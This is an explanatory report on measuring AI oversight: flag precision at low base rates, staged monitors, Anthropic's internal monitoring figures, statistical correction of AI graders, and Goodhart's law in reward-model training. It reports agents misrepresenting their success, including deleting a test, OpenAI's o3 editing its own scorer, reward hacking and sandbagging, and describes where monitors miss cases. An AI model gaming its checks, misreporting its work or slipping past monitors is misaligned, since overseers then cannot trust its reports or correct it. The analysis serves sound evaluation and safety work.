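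The index is more relevant to the other way of meeting Anthropic's threshold, which is a model that can replace all of its researchers and engineers. A company whose AI isn't fully autonomous in any measured area is unlikely to have such a model. This is useful evidence that the threshold wasn't crossed that way, even if the 26% figure is wrong by a factor of two.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

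Data from more models would make the estimate of the pace more precise. If Anthropic keeps releasing models at the same rate, doubling the period after October 2025 from one year to two would reduce the random error in the later slope by a factor of about 2.8. If most of the uncertainty comes from this slope, an estimate of 1.9 would then have an interval of about 1.7 to 2.2, so even after another year, the data might not show whether the true value was above or below 2.

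Evaluators also need to test the models on messy research tasks where people judge the results, and to run older models on the same tasks as a baseline. If progress on those tasks had also roughly doubled in speed, it would be much harder to dismiss the acceleration as a product of the benchmarks.

An experiment could provide better evidence about the cause. Anthropic could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest internal model and teams with only an older one, give both groups the same computing power, and compare how long they take to reach a fixed result. This would measure the newer model's benefit more directly than a poll, though the gain on individual projects might not carry over to the whole company. Keeping the best model from some researchers would also slow their work, so Anthropic might be willing to do it only on a small scale.

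A second outside team with full access could check how METR interpreted the redacted evidence. The two teams might still disagree, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret it, but the check would show how much the conclusion depends on one team's judgement. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should see the full report and could subpoena Anthropic to get it.

A rule written for noisy data would specify, before anyone sees the results, which benchmarks and baseline years to use and whether unreleased models count. It would also specify whether AI has to cause the whole doubling or only a stated share of it, and how to calculate that share. Without these details, two careful evaluators with the same data could reach opposite conclusions about whether the threshold was crossed.

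The rule would then set a probability at which to take each precaution, as the cost rule does. With an error of the size METR reports, an estimate of about 1.5 corresponds to roughly a 5% chance that the pace has doubled. If a missed crossing were 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary precaution, Anthropic should have acted on the Opus 5.5 card's estimate in September. A 5% chance would then justify a measure such as keeping fuller records of AI activity, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The company might reasonably require a higher probability before a long pause in training.

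Since Anthropic's policy also counts expected acceleration, the company would have to give its forecasts to an outside reviewer before training the models they cover. The reviewer could later compare them with the results and publish how often the forecasts were too high or too low.

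## What a single flag means when misbehaviour is rare

When a monitor flags an agent, the chance that the agent really did something wrong depends on how common misbehaviour is, as well as on how good the monitor is. The person who receives the alert may have only a few minutes to decide what to do.

### From error rates to precision

Let s be the monitor's sensitivity, f its false positive rate and p the base rate. A share sp of all transcripts is bad and flagged, and a share f(1 − p) is harmless and flagged. Precision is therefore:

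precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The example monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If 2% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, it flags 160 of the 200 bad ones and 196 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Of its 356 flags, 160 are correct, so its precision is 45%. If only one transcript in 10,000 is bad, precision falls to 0.4%.

| Base rate | Correct flags per million transcripts | False alarms per million | Precision |
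|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 18,000 | 82% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 19,600 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

The same calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by s/f, which is 40 for this monitor. Odds of 1 to 49 become 40 to 49, and odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 250. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but in the second the transcript was much less likely to be bad before it was flagged.

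When misbehaviour is rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching more bad cases does. At a base rate of one in 10,000, catching every bad case would raise precision only from 0.4% to 0.5%. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 12,500 harmless transcripts.

Both of these base rates resemble figures from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. The lower rate matches OpenAI's figure of about 0.01% for metagaming in its internal Codex conversations.

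The base rate also varies between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan on reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the example monitor worked equally well on all three, its precision would be 24%, 63% and 99%. These rates come from test scenarios and may not match real use, but precision would still depend on the base rate there. If a developer makes its agents misbehave less often, each alert about them becomes less likely to be correct, even if the monitor stays the same.

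Flags can be very reliable where cheating is common. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one model reached its answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and another did so in half its runs. People checked all 63 flags for these two models and found every one correct. That result would not carry over to agents that cheat once in 10,000 runs, because even a very low false positive rate would then produce more false alarms than correct flags.

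### Sorting cases and acting on them

A monitor with low precision can still save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose a team has time to read 1,000 transcripts out of a million, and one in 10,000 is bad. A random sample of 1,000 will probably contain no bad transcripts, while a sample of 1,000 from the example monitor's flags will contain about four. If 2% of transcripts were bad, the random sample would contain about 20 bad ones and the flagged sample about 450.

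Suspending an agent at every flag is much harder to justify than having someone read the flagged transcript. At a base rate of 2%, the developer would suspend about six harmless agents for every five that had misbehaved. At one in 10,000, it would suspend 250 harmless agents for each bad one, which is justified only if missing a bad agent does at least 250 times as much harm as suspending a harmless one. The same monitor is therefore good enough to choose which transcripts people read, but usually not to trigger a highly disruptive action by itself.

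A single flag can still justify an action that does little harm if the flag is wrong, such as blocking one command and asking the agent to try something else. A developer needs better evidence before shutting down a customer's agent or reporting an employee, and reading the flagged transcript is often the quickest way to get it.

### The study of AI auditors

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI models had caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which implies a precision of 40%. Hall and Thompson (2026) very probably describe the same study in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

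Hall and Thompson used MALT, a dataset from METR (2025) with 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research problems. Human reviewers had labelled a subset of the transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson used five models as auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. They kept the instructions close to METR's so the results would be comparable, and added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

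Changing the score at which an auditor of this kind flags a transcript makes it flag more or fewer of them. Hall and Thompson compared auditors with each set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts. The best ones caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In METR's 2025 tests, the best monitors caught 80 to 90% at the same false positive rate.

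The MALT test cases include natural misbehaviour as well as behaviour that METR prompted. Some of the reward hacking was quite open. OpenAI's o3, for example, edited the function that scored its work and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept every submission. All the auditors recognised this as cheating. The sandbagging cases were all synthetic, according to OpenTools. They typically came from telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning. A model that underperformed on its own initiative might leave fewer traces, so the 80% is weak evidence of how well auditors would catch it.

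The ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 correct flags also holds only at one base rate. An auditor that catches 98% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 40% when about 3.3% of cases are bad. Its precision would be 29% if 2% of cases were bad, and 0.2% if one in 10,000 were. The example monitor misses ten times as many bad cases, but each of its flags is about twice as strong as evidence because it raises fewer false alarms. The 3,000 false alarms are probably a projection to a larger number of logs, since a 5% false positive rate would produce fewer than 550 across all of MALT.

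Some of the apparent false alarms may be mistakes in the labels. METR expects about 6% of the labels in one part of the dataset to be wrong, which matters when the rate being measured is only 5%. METR reports that its best monitor for reward hacking had an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen bad transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 96% of the time. That is a good result, but AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show what share of flags will be correct in use.

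Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't seem workable when it is very important to catch nearly every case. Their results support the conclusion about catching nearly every case well, since trying to catch more cases produces more false alarms. Using the auditors to estimate how common misbehaviour is also requires a way to correct for their errors.

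### Adding a second stage

Careful review is too expensive to apply to every transcript. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. At around $300 per transcript, reviewing a million would cost $300 million.

Developers therefore review transcripts in stages. A monitor that is cheap to run checks every transcript, a stricter one that costs more to run checks those the first flags, and people review those the second flags. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is bad and the example monitor checks a million. It flags 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 19,998 harmless ones. A second monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% then checks only these 20,078.

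If the two monitors make their mistakes independently, the second one passes on 72 bad transcripts and about 200 harmless ones. People then have to read 272 transcripts instead of 20,078, and about one in four is bad. But the system now misses 28 bad transcripts instead of 20, because a later stage can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped.

But suppose the same transcripts are hard for both monitors, so that the second makes mistakes only where the first does. If the second monitor were run on every transcript, it would wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,999, all of which are among the 19,998 that the first monitor wrongly flagged. The bad transcripts it would miss are ones the first monitor has already missed.

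| | After the first monitor | After the second, independent mistakes | After the second, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 19,998 | 200 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 26% | 0.8% |

With shared mistakes, the second monitor removes only half of the false alarms, and people still have to read more than 10,000 transcripts to find 80 bad ones. Using the same monitor twice would remove no false alarms if it gave the same verdicts each time. Even a modest overlap in mistakes lowers precision a lot. If the second monitor wrongly flags 10% of the harmless transcripts it receives instead of 1%, precision drops from 26% to 3.5%.

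A developer can check for this by testing the second monitor on the first one's false alarms. Of 200 such transcripts, the second monitor should flag about two if the mistakes are independent and about 100 if they overlap as in the last column. Testing it on ordinary transcripts wouldn't show the difference, since its false positive rate there is 1% in both cases.

There are reasons to expect some overlap. An agent that tries honestly and fails can look much like one that cheats, especially if it overstates its result. For this reason, *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. It finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling failure from cheating. A monitor can also accept the agent's account of what happened. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the Hugging Face transcripts and found that it would often "uncritically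 adopt the perspective of the agent". An account that persuades one AI reviewer may well persuade another that reads the same text.

Giving the two monitors different evidence should make their mistakes less similar. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, monitors judge the same runs from different amounts of evidence, such as the task and the agent's final report alone, or those plus a complete log of the agent's actions and their results. If an agent deletes a test and leaves this out of its report, the log still contains the deletion. A second stage that reads the log could therefore correct mistakes caused by trusting or distrusting the report.

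*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured how well a two-stage system worked. A language model audited agents' actions, either always or only when a set of rules that took little compute triggered it.

| System | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| With untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
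| With tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned system halved the false alarms and used about 70% less text, but missed more unsafe runs. If 2% of runs were unsafe, its precision would be 20%, compared with 12% for the language model alone. With untuned rules, the system did worse on both kinds of error, and its precision would be 5%. Adding a stage therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and four of every five flags from the best version would still be false alarms.

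### Anthropic's monitoring figures

Anthropic uses staged review for its own agents. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish figures on how well they oversee their agents, and gave Anthropic's own for August. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that an online monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

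An offline monitor also reviews the agents' activity. According to Business Today, it flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000 for further review, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

These figures limit how high the false positive rates can be. If the online monitor blocked only one action in 47,000, it can't have wrongly blocked a much larger share of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate is at most about 0.002%. The example monitor's rate is about 2%, which would mean blocking 20 million harmless actions out of a billion. By the same reasoning, the offline monitor's false positive rate is at most about 0.2%. Even so, most of its flags could be wrong. If one transcript in 10,000 were bad and the monitor caught 80% of those, between 4 and 8% of its flags would be correct.

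Problems can also look rarer when counted per action than per agent. A billion actions shared among 30,000 agents is about 33,000 each, so an agent working all month would have an action blocked about once every six weeks. False alarms also add up across actions. If the example monitor judged each of 50 actions separately and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one action in 64% of harmless transcripts. A monitor that screens every action therefore needs a far lower false positive rate than one that judges the whole transcript once.

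The published figures don't show how many of the blocks were justified, how many of the 50 weekly cases were real or, most importantly, how many bad actions the monitors missed. One block in 47,000 comes to about 21,000 blocks per billion actions. Suppose half of them were justified. Anthropic would have reported the same block rate whether the monitors caught 95% of bad actions and missed about 560, or caught 5% and missed about 200,000.

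Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that individual agents rarely misbehave. That could be true even if the monitor caught only 5% of bad actions, because about one action in 4,700 would then be bad. But 200,000 bad actions a month would go unnoticed, which would be a serious problem if some of them could do lasting harm. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic proposes measuring oversight by how much activity a company monitors, how long review takes and how often monitors flag something. A company could do well on all three measures with a monitor that misses most misbehaviour.

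### Measuring what a monitor misses

The most direct way to find missed cases is to have people read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, but this takes far too long when misbehaviour is rare. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the example monitor leaves 20 bad transcripts among about 980,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers would read 49,000 transcripts on average for each bad one they found.

Evaluators can instead plant known cases and count how many the monitor catches. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* did this by inserting the correct answer into runs that its detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing in the agent's work could account for the answer. It therefore missed about 5% of them, although with so few runs the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 17%. It also flagged 2 of the 45 runs in which code that the agent had run produced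 the answer.

A result from planted cases applies to real misbehaviour only if those cases resemble it. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending on the test cases.

Uncertainty this large about the miss rate hardly affects the probability that a flagged transcript is bad. With a false positive rate of 2% and a base rate of 2%, precision would be 50% at the lowest miss rate and 44% at the highest. The uncertainty matters much more to someone who relies on the absence of flags, because the monitor would miss 50 out of 10,000 bad transcripts at the lowest miss rate and 2,300 at the highest.

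## Whether a few human labels can correct an automated score

Hall and Thompson found AI auditors useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, even though many of the auditors' flags are wrong. This is possible because an evaluator who knows the error rates can correct an average over many cases, but not the verdict on a single case. A developer who knows the example monitor's error rates can use its flag rate to calculate how many transcripts are bad, but not which ones.

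### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If s is the monitor's sensitivity, f its false positive rate and p the true rate of misbehaviour, the share of transcripts it flags is F = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

p = (F − f) / (s − f)

The true rate is the flag rate minus the false positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. This formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from a 1978 article on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the example monitor, a flag rate of 3.56% gives a true rate of (0.0356 − 0.02)/0.78, or 2%.

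The developer has to estimate both error rates from transcripts that people have labelled. When misbehaviour is rare, a small mistake in estimating the false positive rate can make the corrected rate useless. The table shows the corrected rate when that estimate is right and when it is off by half a percentage point.

| True rate | Flag rate | Corrected, if the developer thinks f is 1.5% | If 2% (correct) | If 2.5% |
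|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.56% | 2.62% | 2% | 1.37% |
| 0.1% | 2.08% | 0.74% | 0.1% | −0.54% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the result is either seven times too high or negative, which is impossible. Nearly all of the flags are false alarms, so the developer is subtracting one number from another of almost the same size. Mistakes about sensitivity distort the result much less, because they change it by about the same factor whatever the true rate is. If sensitivity is really 40% and the developer thinks it is 80%, the corrected rate is about half of the true one, whether that is 2% or 0.1%.

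The formula is almost useless for very rare misbehaviour. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is bad and the developer wants a standard error of half that rate. The developer would need about 13 million labelled transcripts to estimate the false positive rate precisely enough. Reading 40,000 random transcripts and counting the bad ones would give the same precision without any monitor.

A better method for rare events is to have people read the flagged transcripts and then correct only for the bad ones the monitor missed. If people read all 20,078 flagged transcripts out of a million and confirm that 80 are bad, the developer divides 80 by the monitor's sensitivity of 0.8 and estimates that 100 of the million were bad. The false positive rate no longer affects the estimate. If the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 23%, the range the UK AI Security Institute found for one monitor, the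 estimate would be between 80 and 104.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average score without estimating the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and it works in four steps:

1. The AI grader scores a large number of answers.
2. People label a small random sample from the same population, which the AI grader also scores.
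3. The evaluator calculates the grader's average error on that sample.
4. The evaluator subtracts this error from the grader's average score on the large set.

If gᵢ is the grader's score for answer i, yⱼ is the human label for answer j, N is the number of answers in the large set and n is the number of human labels, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ − (1/n) Σ (gⱼ − yⱼ)

Suppose an AI grader passes 78% of 10,000 answers from a customer service chatbot. People label another 400 random answers. The grader passes 316 of these (79%) and people pass 284 (71%), so the grader's pass rate is 8 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 78% gives a corrected pass rate of 70%.

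The variance of this estimate has two parts:

Var(θ̂) = Var(g)/N + Var(g − y)/n

The first part is very small because N is large. The second depends on how much the grader's error varies from one answer to another. Suppose that, among the 400 answers people labeled, the grader passed 44 that people failed and failed 12 that people passed. The variance of the error is then 56/400 − 0.08², or 0.134, and the standard error of the corrected rate is 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about 66% to 74%. The usual formula would give the grader's uncorrected score an interval of only 77% to 79%, because it treats every verdict as correct.

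The 400 human labels alone would give a pass rate of 71% with a standard error of 2.3 points. Using the grader as well therefore improves precision as much as about 190 extra labels would. The method needs no assumptions about how the grader works, but the labelled answers have to be a random sample of the kind of answer the evaluator wants to know about.

The correction can also make an estimate worse. If the grader's errors vary a lot, subtracting their average adds more noise than the grader's extra scores remove. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much weight the grader gets. In the binary case, the tuned estimate is:

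θ̂(λ) = λ × (prediction-powered estimate) + (1 − λ) × (average of the human labels)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. With the best λ, the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. In the chatbot example, the best λ is about 0.69, and the standard error falls from 1.9 points to 1.8.

The choice of method matters more for the example monitor. Suppose 2% of transcripts are bad, people label a random sample of 500, and the monitor checks a practically unlimited number of others. The variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) then give these standard errors:

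| Method | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.63 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.86 points |
| Prediction-powered, original | 0.68 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.51 points |

With so few labels, the developer would do better to ignore the monitor than to use either the Rogan-Gladen correction or the original prediction-powered method. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned method is at least as precise as the others when verdicts are yes-or-no and the random samples are large.

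They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. With 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the tuned method gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out little. Even the tuned method's intervals would be too wide to tell two similar models apart.

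### How many labels a grader can save

The number of human labels a grader can save depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the true ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that n human labels combined with a grader can be worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone, no matter how many answers the grader scores. For the example monitor at a base rate of 2%, ρ² is 0.35, so 500 labels can be worth at most 766.

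Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the grader. If the grader's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The grader can then at most halve the number of labels needed, so an evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without a grader still needs at least 500 with one.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a grader also gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The most useful grader of this kind catches every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes by rejecting correct ones. It rejects 20% of the answers, and half of those rejections are wrong. ρ² is then 0.44, and each human label used with the grader is worth 1.8 labels used alone. A grader that simply accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels. High agreement with people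 therefore doesn't show that a grader saves labels.

The limit applies to unbiased estimates of a yes-or-no outcome when the labels come from a simple random sample and there is no other information about which answers the grader is likely to get wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the prediction-powered method when the grader gives probabilities instead of verdicts. The reduction in labels can be larger if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. This could apply to a monitor that only has to find a deleted test in a log.

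In experiments on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that adding an automated grader mostly reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two. The clearest exception was when the best models available graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. They also tested dividing the answers into groups, such as easy and hard questions, and correcting each group separately. This rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, building the grader's true and false positive rates into the estimate and letting them differ between kinds of output.

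Later results suggest that savings depend heavily on the task. Lee and colleagues tested their version of the Rogan-Gladen method with seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena data. None made the estimate more precise than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale*, a field test from October 2026, found almost no benefit from combining AI graders' scores with workers' ratings. The best grader explained only 8.5% of the variation in those ratings, so adding its scores could make 100 ratings as informative as 109 at most. Adjusting the graders' scores removed nearly all of their average bias, but so did replacing every score with a constant based on the workers' ratings. Removing the bias from an average therefore doesn't prove that the grader contributed any information.

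All these methods correct the score towards what human labellers would say. If the labellers wrongly call 1% of harmless transcripts bad, a true rate of 2% will be estimated as about 3%, and more labels from the same people won't reveal the mistake.

### Reusing labels for another period or model

Human labels are expensive, so developers will want to reuse old ones. This is risky with the prediction-powered method because the grader's average error depends on the base rate. When 2% of transcripts are bad, the example monitor's flag rate is 1.56 points too high. If only 1% are bad, the flag rate falls to 2.78%, and subtracting the old 1.56 points gives an estimate of 1.22%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives exactly 1%, because it assumes only that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same.

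Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it lets a developer build a large archive of labelled transcripts and use it for years. With 10,000 harmless and 500 bad transcripts in the archive, the standard error at a true rate of 2% would be about 0.2 percentage points, much lower than any of the methods achieved with 500 new labels.

But the correction fails if the error rates change. In the earlier example, where the false positive rate rose, it would convert the flag rate of 3.77% into an estimated misbehaviour rate of 2.3%, although the true rate had fallen to 1%. The developer therefore still needs some new labels each quarter.

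Error rates can also differ between two models tested on the same day. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI graders mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better.

| Method | Gemma's lead, graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
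| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its 95% interval excluded zero with both graders. The formula divides by s − f, which magnifies any mismatch when that difference is small. The difference is 0.78 for the example monitor, but when Mistral Large graded the biology answers, it was only 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's. Separate labels gave the right direction, but the estimated lead was about three times too large.

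Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the grader's error rates for each model, with intervals, and say whether the models shared a set of labels. If s − f is small or differs clearly between the models, they should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better result. But a shared correction can mislead even without these warning signs. In mathematics, the two models were nearly equal and the grader's error rates looked similar enough, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points. Checking the error rates for both models also requires labels for both, which reduces the expected saving.

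A published confidence interval should include the uncertainty from both the human labels and the test questions. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

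### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers also use AI graders to choose among answers. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Correcting the grader's average doesn't improve this choice, because subtracting 8 points from every score doesn't change which answer scores highest.

A grader can even correlate strongly with true quality and be useless for this purpose. Suppose it scores four answers to an easy prompt and four to a hard one:

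| Prompt | True quality of the four answers | Grader's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95, 90, 90, 85 | 90, 90, 90, 90 |
| Hard | 45, 40, 40, 35 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |

The correlation across all eight answers is 0.99 because the grader gives higher scores to answers to the easy prompt. But it gives all the answers to each prompt the same score, so choosing among them by score is no better than choosing at random.

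Landesberg (March 2026) found a milder version of this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have produced. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

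Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the grader's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Based on these figures, agreement about answers to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The grader also used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons.

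The test set can also hide the problem. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the grader was no better at telling the good ones apart. An evaluator should therefore test a grader on answers that are as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between.

Recalibrating the scores against the reference scores didn't fix the selection. Across five other graders, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the benefit from selection almost unchanged. This kind of recalibration can stretch or compress the scale, but it can't correct the order when a worse answer scores above a better one.

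Correcting for a known bias can improve a grader's ranking or make it worse. Graders often give longer answers higher scores, so an evaluator might subtract the effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helped when length had nothing to do with quality. But on a set of summaries where people also rated longer ones higher, the grader found 52% of the best summaries before the correction and 43% after it.

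Changing how the grader works is more promising. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the benefit from selection rose from 21% to 61% of the maximum. Some very easy comparisons inflated these figures, and in a stricter test with four answers, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. A better grader, GPT-5.2, also helped. It had a correlation of 0.70 among answers to the same prompt and achieved 69% of the maximum benefit, though on a smaller sample of 500 prompts.

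### Which uses correction can rescue

Caban's demand for validation is therefore easiest to meet when a decision depends on a rate or an average. In the chatbot example, the grader's score was 8 points too high. Even so, 400 labels are enough to conclude that people would pass more than 65% of the answers, but not that they would pass more than 70%. A few hundred labels can also correct a comparison between two models if each model has its own sample and the difference is large.

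Suspending an agent or choosing an answer requires a correct verdict on that particular case, so the developer has to improve the grader or have a person review the case. Human labels also can't correct scores for a population they don't represent. Labels from programming sessions, for example, can't be used to estimate how often the same monitor is wrong about customer service agents.

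## What happens when models are trained or selected on the metric

A few hundred labels can correct a grader's average score, but that doesn't make the grader safe to train a model on. Suppose an AI grader scores answers from 0 to 100 and is usually accurate, but gives 100 to any answer containing a certain odd phrase, which appears in one answer in 1,000. The fault raises the average score by at most 0.1 points, and an evaluator who checks 500 random answers has a 61% chance of never seeing the phrase.

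Suppose a developer now uses the same grader to choose the best of several answers to each prompt. With 10 answers per prompt, about 1% of the sets include an answer with the phrase. With 1,000 answers, 63% do, and with 10,000, nearly all do. When a set includes such an answer, the developer will probably pick it, however bad it is. Training on the scores has a similar effect, because a model that gets a high score for the phrase becomes more likely to use it again. A fault that hardly matters in a random sample can therefore largely determine the result when a developer selects or trains for high scores.

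The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this idea to AI systems. Goodhart's law is often shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which covers several different mechanisms.

### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each.

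The regressional form comes from noise. If a score is the true value plus random error, the highest scores tend to belong to models that were both good and lucky. When both parts are normally distributed and the error averages zero, the expected true value of a model with score x is:

E[X | x] = μ + (x − μ) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the metric's error has a standard deviation of 4, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably only 3.6 points better than average. The top scorer is still the best choice, and a developer who knows both standard deviations can correct its score.

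In the extremal form, optimisation pushes a model outside the range in which the score tracked quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers train a reward model on human choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. The researchers had seen models learn to write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

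The causal form arises when score and quality are correlated only because something else affects both. For example, if careful agents tend to write detailed reports, a grader may learn to reward detail. Training on that grader produces more detailed reports, but the work they describe may be as careless as before.

In the adversarial form, a model or developer games the metric on purpose. For example, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work, and a developer might game a metric to rank high on a leaderboard.

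Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a symptom doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Any of the four mechanisms could raise a benchmark score while users see no improvement, and the remedies differ. For example, shrinking a score towards the average corrects for luck but not for an agent that edits the scorer.

### The 2022 experiment on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, studied how far a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model before true quality falls. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

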